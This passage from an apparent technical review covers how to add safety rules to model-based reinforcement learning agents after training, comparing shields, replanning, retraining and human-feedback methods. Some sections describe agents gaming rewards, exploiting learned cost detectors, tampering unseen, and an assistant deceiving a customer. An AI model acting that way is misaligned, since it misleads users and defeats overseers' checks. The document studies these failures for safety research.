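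PROCO needs a state described by named variables, such as positions and speeds, and does not yet handle camera images. It also trains a new policy, so owners can't keep the old one. But they could reuse its way of generating violations, because a safety filter can also learn from imagined data.

### How far ahead to look

Longer imagined runs made little difference in PROCO's speed-limit tasks, where the model was fairly accurate. In the navigation tasks, which are harder to model, longer runs made the policy less safe.

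Looking only a short way ahead can also fail, as it did for the robot whose five-step shield braked too late to avoid the wall. *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a conveyor belt that ends in a pool of acid. If the ride takes 20 steps and the agent predicts only 15 steps ahead, it detects the acid only when it can no longer get off.

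A longer prediction can detect the acid in time, but it also accumulates more error. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 centimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent. After n steps, the error in centimetres is

(1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

This error comes to 16 centimetres after 10 steps, 57 centimetres after 20 and more than 11 metres after 50. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a robot that needs one second to stop has to look 10 steps ahead. At twice the speed, it has to look 20 steps ahead, where its predictions are less accurate, and it has less time to correct them.

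Thomas and colleagues argue that a short horizon is often enough. They assume that once a violation becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. For a car about to hit something, H* is at most the number of steps it needs to stop. The conveyor belt also satisfies the assumption, but its H* is about 20.

The assumption lets them calculate how large a penalty for violations has to be. In their training problem, an agent that enters a forbidden state stays there and receives −C at every later step. An action that makes a violation unavoidable can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before the penalties begin. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, earning at least the lowest reward, r_min, at each step. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is always better if

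C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

On the map, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, after which the reward is 0, so r_min is −1 and r_max is 0. With γ = 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed 1.11 for a horizon of 10 steps and 2.73 for a horizon of 100. Penalties this large make a detour of any length better than entering a forbidden state, because the penalty repeats forever and is larger at each step than the penalty of 1 for a step of the detour.

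This calculation requires knowing the true effects of actions. The team assumes that a learned model outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and they value each action by the worst state in the set. They prove that the action with the highest worst-case value is safe if that value is at least what the agent would get by earning r_min forever. Far from the recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that any action is safe.

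Thomas and colleagues averaged over an ensemble rather than taking the worst case, which made the agent too cautious, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover their experiments. They trained four simulated robots to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and one had to avoid touching the ground with its head. With predictions of 10 steps, their method earned rewards similar to or better than those of several model-free methods, with only a fraction of the violations. All the agents learned from scratch, and the violations compared are those that happened during learning.

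Another way to allow for model error is to keep the system further from unsafe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a 2025 result that a control barrier function in latent space keeps the real system safe if its margin to the unsafe set is proportional to the error of the latent predictions. To use this result, owners need an upper bound on the error near the unsafe set, where they have the least data.

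### Sampling futures and estimating the rest

A shield can also use the learned model to estimate how likely the current policy is to enter a forbidden state soon. Latent shielding, a 2021 method, did this for the next 15 steps. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, it added noise to the predicted actions, which exaggerated the risk and made the agent too cautious.

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extend their own method, approximate model-based shielding, to robots with continuous movements. Before each action, the shield simulates the task policy many times in a DreamerV3 world model, for n steps each time, and a trained cost predictor marks violations in these simulations. A safety critic, a network that estimates the policy's future cost, can account for what happens after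 the last predicted step. If too few of the sampled futures are safe, a backup policy trained to minimise cost takes over.

A critic of this kind could detect the acid from the start of the belt without predicting all 20 steps. But it learns from trajectories that the world model generates, so it can inherit the model's errors.

The team prove how many futures the shield needs. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability of staying safe for n steps, and δ the chance of a larger one. With an exact model, the number of samples m has to satisfy

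m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

and with a learned model

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this means 265 futures with an exact model and 1,060 with a learned one. The second bound also requires the model to be accurate in every state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted distribution of the next state differs from the true one, may not exceed

ε² / (2n²)

This implies that each one-step probability must be within ε/(2n) of its true value. With ε = 0.1 and n = 20, the limit is 0.25 percentage points. Over 20 steps, errors of that size add up to at most 5 percentage points, or half of ε, and the extra samples keep the sampling error within the other half. If the robot slides from A into B 10 per cent of the time and the model predicts that it never does, the error is 40 times the limit. Drawing more samples wouldn't reduce this error, because they would only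 give a more precise estimate of what the model predicts.

Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and say that it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space. They add that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. However, a careful agent seldom visits those states.

They tested the shield on three Safety Gym tasks with camera images and compared it with a DreamerV3 agent that learned with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The figures are averages over five runs, and the violations counted are those during training.

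| Task | Training frames | Return with shield | Return with Lagrangian penalty | Violations with shield | Violations with Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 1 million | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| Point robot, harder course | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| Car | 1 million | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

The shield prevented between 43 and 63 per cent of the violations, but thousands remained. Both agents started without knowledge of the environment, so the shield relied on a poor model at first. An owner who already has a good world model would avoid some of those early violations, though the experiments don't measure how many.

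The shielded policy in the table also learned from a penalty on predicted cost. When the team used the shield with a policy that learned only from rewards, its returns varied widely. They suspect that the policy kept heading for the forbidden area while the backup policy kept braking, like the shielded robot that drives back and forth between S and A. Adding the penalty was their remedy, but it changes the task policy, so owners who want to leave that policy as it is can't use it.

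### When the owners announce the rule late

A late announcement can make the shortage of data worse, depending on what the agent did beforehand. The robot on the map has more data about B than it would have if the owners had forbidden B from the start, but none about the long route.

UNISafe would handle that gap badly. Its uncertainty would be low at B, so it would allow B until somebody labelled it, and it might treat C, D and E as forbidden because they are unfamiliar. If it did, the robot would have no permitted route to the goal once the owners labelled B. They would have to record it driving the long way round, which is harmless in this case, before it could use that route.

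Recordings are scarce, however, if the rule forbids something the agent has seldom or never done. The researchers who built the Skittles filter knew the rule in advance, so they could record deliberate spills. Owners who decide only later that a bag must not tear probably have no recordings of torn bags. They would have to tear some on purpose, which is acceptable with bags of sweets, but deliberately harming patients or pedestrians to collect data is not.

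Imagined violations can replace real ones only when the model can predict them from safe data. A robot moves the same way inside a marked area as outside it, so recordings from outside are a good guide. The same is true of B. But a torn bag behaves differently from an intact one, and a model that has seen only intact bags has little basis for predicting when one will tear.

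## Is it better to replan or to retrain?

Even if the owners have a world model that predicts well around B and a detector that recognises B in the latent state, the rule has no effect until it changes how the robot chooses its actions. The owners can let the robot plan with the model before every action, retrain its policy in imagination, or fine-tune the policy on new experience in the real environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first option decision-time planning and the second background planning.

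| | Plan at every step | Retrain in imagination | Fine-tune in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owners train | The detector, and a cost critic if the planner looks only a short way ahead | The detector, a cost critic and the policy | The policy and a cost critic, often the world model too |
| Labels | Recorded states marked as forbidden or not | The same | A label for every new step |
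| New experience | None, if the recordings cover the rule | None, if the recordings cover the rule | Some, probably including violations |
| Computation per action | Often thousands of model predictions | One pass through the encoder and the policy | Usually the same as for a retrained policy |
| Task performance | Depends on how far and how widely the planner searches | Can include skills that a short search misses, but training may damage old ones | Often drops at first, then improves |

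### The case for each

A planner applies the new rule at its next decision, and the owners can withdraw it just as quickly. Adding a rule after training also changes the agent's task. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the classical versions of decision-time planning did worse than those of background planning. The modern versions did as well or better, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a changed task.

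Replanning makes the robot depend on its model at every step, and on details of the search that have little to do with the model's quality. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score only the last state of a plan but carry out only its first few actions before planning again. This can make a good model look bad. Scoring the last state the robot would reach before replanning fixed the problem on two tasks, and adding up costs along the way helped on others. Another problem, noted in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023), is that an agent's stored values may not be well defined for states that its model predicts.

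Retraining does the slow computation in advance, and the owners can test the finished policy at length before they release it. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes a driving system that learns from recordings alone, by training its policy on the predictions of a world model. The model predicts safety estimates along with future states. But a policy trained on a model's predictions can learn the model's mistakes, and until training finishes, the owners have to stop the robot or let it keep driving through B. Retraining can also degrade skills unrelated to B.

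### SafeDreamer: one kind of model, used both ways

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest like-for-like comparison. It extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts the cost of each state, then builds three agents on this kind of world model.

The first, called OSRP, plans before each action with a sampling search like DINO-WM's. The search runs for six rounds, each with 500 sequences of 15 actions. OSRP scales up each sequence's predicted cost to a whole episode and checks whether the scaled cost stays under a limit of 2. If enough sequences pass, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward for the next round; otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.

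An episode has 1,000 steps, so the limit of 2 allows a total predicted cost of

2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03

over the 15 steps, ignoring the discount. A plan with one certain violation fails easily. Huang and colleagues didn't set the limit to zero because the network can predict a tiny cost even for a perfectly safe state, and then no plan would pass.

The second agent, OSRP-Lag, adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. It ranks the plans that pass by reward minus the multiplier times long-term cost, so it can account for dangers more than 15 steps away. The third, BSRP-Lag, uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on imagined runs of 15 steps, and the policy then acts without planning.

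For each action, the first agent makes 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 one-step predictions, while the third only updates its latent state and runs the policy once. Huang and colleagues developed the third agent because planning takes too long for some real-time uses, and *RSS Dreamer* also describes SafeDreamer's planning as computationally intensive.

Huang and colleagues tested the agents on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also trains a policy with a world model, with 94.3 per cent less cost, the benchmark's measure of safety violations. Neither planning nor policy training was better on every task. OSRP earned more than BSRP-Lag on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements while acting. BSRP-Lag did better at pushing a box. The robot does this best by wedging its head into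 a gap in the box, a technique that both planners had trouble finding. Huang and colleagues suggest that the plans were too short and too few.

A better model wouldn't necessarily have helped. In the same paper, a planner that used the real simulator as its model, with 150 sequences and no critic, still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. The paper attributes this to the planner's short horizon.

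Following the rule reduced reward more in some tasks than in others. In a car-racing game where the wheels must not skid, BSRP-Lag had a cost per episode of 0.04, compared with 580 for unconstrained DreamerV3, and lost less than 2 per cent of the reward. On a simulated Formula One track with barriers, it reduced the cost from 56 to 0.43 but lost 21 per cent of the reward.

None of this tests a rule added after training. Huang and colleagues trained the cost predictor together with the world model, using costs that the environment reported at every step, so training favored latent states that kept the information needed to apply the rule. The agents also collected their data with the rule already in force. Huang and colleagues suggest pretraining a world model on many tasks and then examining whether it helps to make new tasks safe, which would come closer to testing a rule added later.

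The 2023 paper reports most of its comparisons between the agents as curves. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for the planning version and the policy version on five camera tasks.

| Task | Reward, planning | Reward, policy | Cost, planning | Cost, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 20.1 | 19.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 12.4 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
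| Point robot, push a box | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.0 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Car, more obstacles | 11.2 | 9.8 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The planner again did better with the buttons, which come with moving obstacles, and the policy did better with the box. The policy was safer on all five tasks, but it had the advantage of training on recordings for a million steps before both versions learned in the simulator for 500,000 steps.

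### Using a plan only when it beats the policy

Latyshev and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called SPOWL. Its planner looks only three steps ahead and relies on learned values after that. The planner runs the current policy through the world model and uses the average predicted reward and cost as the standard a plan has to meet. This standard replaces a fixed cost limit, because low limits stopped the agent from learning and higher ones led to many more violations.

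More than 60 per cent of the actions in their tests came from planning. Planning alone earned more reward than the policy alone on a simple navigation task, while the policy alone learned faster with the four-legged Doggo. Planning also helped avoid violations when the robot pushed a box, the task on which SafeDreamer's planners had struggled. So the policy's advantage on that task seems to depend on the system.

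The next table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, the unconstrained planner SPOWL builds on, and with SafeDreamer. All three trained for 5 million steps on measured positions and distances instead of images.

| Task | Reward, TD-MPC2 | Reward, SPOWL | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, TD-MPC2 | Cost, SPOWL | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 27.5 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.3 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
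| Point, more obstacles | 27.4 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 179.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Point, push a box | 20.8 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Point, press buttons | 33.4 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 103.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.6 | 51.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Doggo, reach goals | 27.9 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 72.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ant, reach goals | 61.0 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 2.0 | 0 |

SPOWL removed at least 94 per cent of the cost on every task, but lost between 2 per cent of the reward on the easiest navigation task and 70 per cent on the task with buttons. The comparison with SafeDreamer is less reliable. SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, so it couldn't start collecting data for the ant. It also did much better on the first task in Cao and colleagues' camera tests.

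The two teams also disagree about reconstruction, which means training the model to reproduce its observations. Huang and colleagues found that the agent's cost didn't fall without it, while Latyshev and colleagues found that adding it reduced reward and didn't improve safety. The results may differ because an encoder can lose far more information from images than from a short list of measurements.

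SPOWL's standard for plans creates a problem when a rule is added after training. On the map, the long route returns −4, less than the old policy's −3, so the planner rejects it and the robot drives through B as before. The owners would have to retrain the policy under the rule before they could use its performance as a standard.

### Fine-tuning without losing the old policy

Cao and colleagues start with a policy trained on recordings and want to improve it in the real environment. They give two reasons why ordinary fine-tuning often goes badly. The new experience differs from the recordings, so performance drops and violations rise at first. Methods designed for fixed recordings are also so cautious that the policy improves little afterwards.

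Their method, FOSP, freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and each action gets a score:

score = predicted reward / highest possible reward − predicted cost / highest possible cost

The agent then picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(score/α), where α controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the old policy's action scores 0.5, the new policy's scores 0.3 and α is 0.1, the agent takes the old policy's action 88 per cent of the time. The agent takes the new policy's action more often as that policy improves.

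In simulation, the team first trained on 600 recordings per task, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Training the world model on these recordings alone gave an average cost of 7.6 and a reward of 11.1 over the five tasks above. After 500,000 steps of new experience, the cost was 0.5 and the reward 16.2. New experience also reduced the cost of the policy version of SafeDreamer from 7.8 to 1.0. For both methods, imagination based on a modest set of recordings wasn't enough to bring the cost close to zero.

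Training also required a balance of safe and unsafe recordings. With mostly safe recordings, the agent became too aggressive and often violated the constraint, because its model couldn't predict costs well. It became too cautious to explore when most of the recordings were unsafe.

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting anything. They added obstacles and targets that were not in the recordings, fine-tuned for 40 gradient steps, and ran 20 tests at each stage.

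| New task | Success before | Success during | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions during | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

This is quick learning for a real robot, but the arm still collided in at least one run in five afterwards, and more often while it was learning. People also had to mark collisions and successes by hand. Only the obstacles were new, since the rule against hitting them already existed.

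In a simulated test closer to adding a rule after training, the team trained agents on one navigation task and fine-tuned them on another with more kinds of unsafe area. FOSP performed better than SafeDreamer there and had fewer violations during fine-tuning.

FOSP's frozen policy is useful because it was already fairly safe, but the map robot's old policy isn't safe under the new rule and would propose A every time. The owners should relabel the old logs and train the cost estimates on them before the robot drives again, so that it doesn't at first follow the old policy into B.

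### Retraining a robot policy inside a video model

In *SafeDojo* (2026), a team from Peking University and other institutions retrained a much larger policy, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The team's world model was a video generator with 14 billion parameters that predicts what the camera would show after each group of eight actions.

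For each of four groups of simulated tasks, they fine-tuned the video model on 1,500 recordings, half of which contained a collision. They then trained a 1-million-parameter network to predict the probability of contact at each step. To improve the policy, they sampled 16 attempts at the same task inside the video model, scored each for success and contact, and trained the policy to make the better attempts more likely. A Lagrange multiplier determined how heavily contact was penalized.

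The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. Suppose an attempt touches an obstacle for three steps, with a predicted probability of 0.95 each time and zero everywhere else. Its cost is

3 × 0.95 / 16 = 0.18

which is within budget. An average over all 240 steps would have been only 0.01, so the measure does emphasise short contacts, but it still lets some of them through. The team state that meeting this budget in imagination doesn't establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

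The next table shows results averaged over 16 simulated tasks. The starting policy had learned from collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a safety filter to it, SafeVLA retrains it under a constraint without a world model, and WMPO retrains it in a world model for task success alone.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
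| Starting policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| WMPO | 64.4% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

An owner who wants the most tasks completed safely would choose SafeDojo, but if collisions must never happen, they might prefer the filter, which prevented more of them even though the robot then completed far fewer tasks. WMPO's result suggests that some of SafeDojo's gain came from simply doing the tasks better. With obstacles in places the robot hadn't met in training, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared, with 49.6 per cent of tasks completed safely against SafeVLA's 49.5 per cent.

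The team also ran five tasks on real robots, ten times each. SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of the runs safely, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA and 10 per cent for the starting policy. They had adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. This is the best evidence here that a policy can learn to avoid accidents without causing any in the real world, though there were few trials.

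Training in imagination also needed fewer simulated accidents. One SafeVLA policy had 4,282 unsafe runs during training, while SafeDojo used 750 recorded collisions for a whole group of tasks.

SafeDojo comes closer than SafeDreamer to allowing a rule to be added after training, because its contact predictor was a separate network. But the team had collected the collision data with this rule in mind. For another rule, owners would need recordings that cover it, new labels, another small predictor and another round of policy training for every task, since each task had its own policy. The team used 32 high-end graphics processors for policy training, which was also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. On one task, the share of safe completions was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

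Planning with such a model would be even harder, because a search like SafeDreamer's would need to predict tens of thousands of video frames before each action. For robots with world models this large, retraining is probably the only practical choice of the two for now.

### Turning plans into a policy

Where planning is possible but slow, owners can start with it and later compile the planner into a policy, as LeCun proposes. Researchers also call this distillation, and *Bellman* (2021), which describes a software toolbox for model-based reinforcement learning, mentions it under the name of behaviour cloning. It works as follows:

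1. Run the planner under the new rule, in the world or in the model, and record each state with the action that the planner chose.
2. Train the network to predict the action from the state. This step needs no rewards or cost labels, because the planner has already taken them into account.
3. Let the network act inside the model. Where it reaches states that the recordings don't cover, run the planner from there and add its choices to the training set.

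With SafeDreamer's settings, producing 10,000 examples takes 450 million predictions, but the owners make these only once, while replanning requires new predictions at every action for as long as the robot runs.

A network trained to copy the planner isn't bound by the planner's hard constraints. By the arithmetic of LeCun's formula for language models, a network that departs from the planner in 1 per cent of its decisions has a 63 per cent chance of departing at least once in 100 decisions. Most departures will be harmless, but nothing in the training makes them rarer near the forbidden set. A shield around the network could block some of the harmful ones.

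The third step matters even on the map. From S, the planner always takes the long route, so it produces examples for S, C, D and E but none for A. If the owners fine-tune the old policy on those four examples, the robot turns towards C as it should. But it has learned nothing new about A, and if someone sets it down there, it may still drive into B. To prevent this, the owners can start the planner at A inside the model, let it look at least five steps ahead, and add the move it chooses, from A back to S, to the training set.

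## Can people say which states are forbidden?

The owners of the map robot can forbid B because B is a place, and a computer can check whether the robot is there by comparing the robot's coordinates with the edges of a rectangle. Many rules that people care about have no such test. Most adults understand "do not deceive the user" and "do not cause irreversible damage", but no planner, shield or training algorithm can apply either rule until someone puts it in a form a machine can evaluate.

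### Rules that don't describe a place

Suppose an automated assistant tells a customer that a flight leaves at nine when it leaves at eight. If the assistant had only an outdated timetable, the answer was a mistake. If it had the correct timetable, and its training had rewarded it for selling second tickets to people who miss their flights, the answer was arguably deception. The screen shows the same words in both cases, so a rule that forbids certain screen contents can't forbid the deception without also forbidding the mistake. To distinguish them, the state would have to include what information the assistant had, what the customer came to believe and why the assistant gave that answer.

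Whether something counts as damage depends on the past. A robot is responsible for a broken vase on the floor if it knocked the vase over, but not if the vase was already lying there broken. Designers can handle this by adding a record of past events to the state. For example, the shield for the hot-water tank counts the seconds since the valve last moved.

"Irreversible" is harder to define. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), describes a proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues to penalise an action according to how many of the initially reachable states the agent can no longer reach afterwards. On the map, the robot at S can reach all seven places, counting S itself. It still can after moving to A, because it can step back. After moving to C, it can reach only C, D, E and the goal, so it has lost three of the seven. The measure therefore penalises the harmless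 move to C but not the move to A. Turner adds that in the real world nobody can restore the exact earlier state of anything, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

Owners can also give examples instead of a definition. AnySafe accepts a picture, other filters accept a sentence, and PROCO has a language model write the cost function. Each handles only the kinds of rule its designers prepared for. A more general method is to learn the rule from people's judgements, as in RLHF for language models. People then need to see dangerous behaviour to label it, preferably without a real robot producing it.

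### Labelling behaviour that never happened

ReQueST, a method from 2019, uses a world model for this. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a world model on random movements or on safe demonstrations.
2. Generate imagined behaviour with the model.
3. Ask the user to give each imagined step a reward, which is low if the step is unsafe.
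4. Train several reward models on these labels. Return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the world model and the learned rewards.

The second step searches for four kinds of behaviour: behaviour on which the reward models disagree, where a label is most informative; behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which is probably unsafe; behaviour unlike anything generated so far; and behaviour with the highest predicted reward. A planner is likely to exploit errors that make the predicted reward too high, and searching for the last kind gives the user a chance to correct them before the agent acts in the real world.

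The first experiments used simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and started its test in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Methods that collected data by acting in the training environment found the goal but never learned about the trap. They crashed in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of tests, while ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero.

Three years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent saw an arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the team trained the world model on recordings of this exploration. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling 700 clips generated by the world model. For each clip, a contractor drew a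 curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free agent ate all three, but even in its best training run it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and those that occurred before deployment were all contractors' mistakes.

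Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, which is encouraging for owners who add a rule late and have no recordings of violations. A new rule would also require repeating only the 10 hours of judging, not the 160 hours of exploring, if the recordings cover it. However, the team didn't test adding a rule to a finished system.

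The method works best when people can mark nearly unsafe states that come before the unsafe ones, such as the strip of floor beside the edge of an arena. When a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there is no such state to mark, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the model's predictions will carry over to porcelain ones.

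People also have to recognise the harm when they see it. In a second version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the model-free agent's reward, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST could learn to avoid the blocks because contractors could see contact with them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise. Deception poses the same problem, because a labeller who sees only what the user sees would mistake a successful deception for good service.

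### Preferences with reasons

In ReQueST, a single number covers both safety and progress on the task. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask people about the two separately. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a car-racing game in which the car should stay off the grass:

1. Train a world model on 600 recorded drives, including some deliberately unsafe ones.
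2. Let a person drive inside the world model, on the grass as well as on the road. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from those drives and ask whether each clip is safe. If both are, ask which is better.
4. Train a reward model on the answers, and plan with it and the world model.

The safety question affects training through the label μ for each pair. If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. A tie gets 0.5, and the labels are reversed when the second clip is better. With total predicted rewards of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

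p = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The training loss for a pair is lowest when p equals μ, and therefore when

R₁ − R₂ = ln( μ / (1 − μ) )

The ideal difference between the two clips' rewards is 1.1 for a label of 0.75, but no finite difference is ideal for a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their proof shows that answers about safety affect training more strongly, but it doesn't establish a limit on how often the car will leave the road. The rule is still part of a reward, so a planner can trade it against speed.

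The method needed much less of people's time than ReQueST. The table gives the effort behind the best model of each kind.

| Method | Time to create the clips | Answers | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 242 minutes of computing | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
| Preferences only | 5 minutes of driving | 500 | 59 minutes |
| DROPJ | 5 minutes of driving | 500 | 66 minutes |

In ten test drives per method, adding the safety question significantly reduced the time the car spent on grass compared with preferences alone (p = 0.004). The car slowed down before bends, and its score fell. When a second person answered the questions, the resulting car never touched the grass and scored about 2,090. A model-free agent that learned from the game's true rewards scored about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

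Wrong answers about speed did little harm. The car still stayed almost entirely on the road when the team corrupted 60 per cent of the answers to questions in which both clips were safe. But the method failed once about 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Among pairs with an unsafe clip, the two people disagreed on only 2 per cent of those they had both answered. That figure makes the method look better than it is, since both had skipped 172 of the 600 questions, often because the clip was ambiguous or the world model had generated something impossible.

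The learned rule differed slightly from the one people intended. The car drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with danger.

Owners with a suitable world model could use DROPJ to add a rule after training without retraining the world model, because the planner needs only a new reward model. However, the planner would replace the agent's old policy, and the evidence so far comes only from racing games.

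### The nearest plan still allowed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a general objection to prohibiting bad behaviours one at a time. If designers block an optimiser's best plan because it is harmful, the next best plan is often a close variant that causes the same harm but falls outside the prohibition. He called this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the owners made the rule. Suppose the map shows a hospital. If the owners forbid B because of wet paint, they want the robot to take the nearest plan still allowed, which is the long route through D. But if they forbid B because the robot's noise wakes patients in the ward next to it, and D runs past the same ward, the robot obeys the rule and still wakes the patients. The owners can also forbid D, but that leaves this robot with no route. In a building with thousands of routes, the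 robot would then take another one past the ward.

Yudkowsky's objection fails if the forbidden set contains every harmful state. As long as the constraint is hard and the world model and detector are correct, no permitted plan causes harm, and a stronger planner only finds a better harmless plan. But if the set omits a harmful state, a stronger planner can be more dangerous, because a longer search is more likely to find a plan that causes an unlisted harm, just as it is more likely to find one that exploits the world model's errors.

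The danger also depends on how well the harmful plans score. A planner doesn't tend to choose an unlisted harm that doesn't raise its score, though it may still cause one by accident. But a harmful plan is often a shortcut to a high score. Turner gives the example of an agent that must find the shortest path of blue tiles and learns to paint red tiles blue.

A harder version of the racing game shows the effect on a small scale. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and labelled unsafe clips 1 if they involved a pothole and 0.95 if they involved grass. The car then hit almost no potholes, but it drove on the grass more often to stay away from them. When the team swapped the two numbers, the car almost never left the road but hit potholes more often. They could correct this because they were measuring both. If they had never thought of grass as a harm, the first result would have looked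 like a success.

A forbidden set that is complete on paper can also become incomplete when a network has to recognise the states in it. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that a planner seeks out situations that its learned cost function misjudges. In one example, an agent whose cost function includes a trained detector of human happiness edits a film until the detector gives it an abnormally good score. The planner that exploited a world model's error about oversized actions did something similar by accident. For a robot that sees through a camera, then, a forbidden set is complete only to the extent that its detector stays accurate on the states the planner's search finds.

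### Permitting changes instead of forbidding states

Turner observes that nobody can list every bad thing an agent might do. He proposes whitelisting, which means listing a few permitted changes and penalising all the others. The agent divides the world into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object might be. A supervisor shows it examples of acceptable changes. If an action changes the probabilities in a way that isn't on the list, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the size of the change.

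For example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to an object being a vase and 0.05 to it being shards. After a collision, these probabilities are reversed. The penalty is proportional to the 0.9 of probability that moved from "vase" to "shards". The list specifies the direction of each change, so the supervisor can permit repairing vases without permitting breaking them.

Turner compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisted one in 100 random grid worlds. Both earned rewards only for reaching a goal quickly. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases, and the whitelisted agent broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

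In a small world, a whitelist and a forbidden set can express the same rule. Permitting only the four moves of the long route has the same effect on the map robot as forbidding all the others. But if the owners forget an item, the robot may enter a dangerous place missing from the forbidden set, whereas with a whitelist it would miss out on a harmless move. With a whitelist, owners mostly add permissions after training. A planner could apply the longer list at its next decision, but the tested agent would need retraining because it learned its values under the penalty.

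Turner acknowledges several limitations of whitelisting. The list covers changes in what objects are but not in the information they hold, so passing a strong magnet over a hard drive incurs no penalty. Whitelisting also depends on how the agent divides the world into objects. An agent that represents a floor as one object counts removing a tile as damage, but it may stop doing so if it later represents the floor as many separate tiles.

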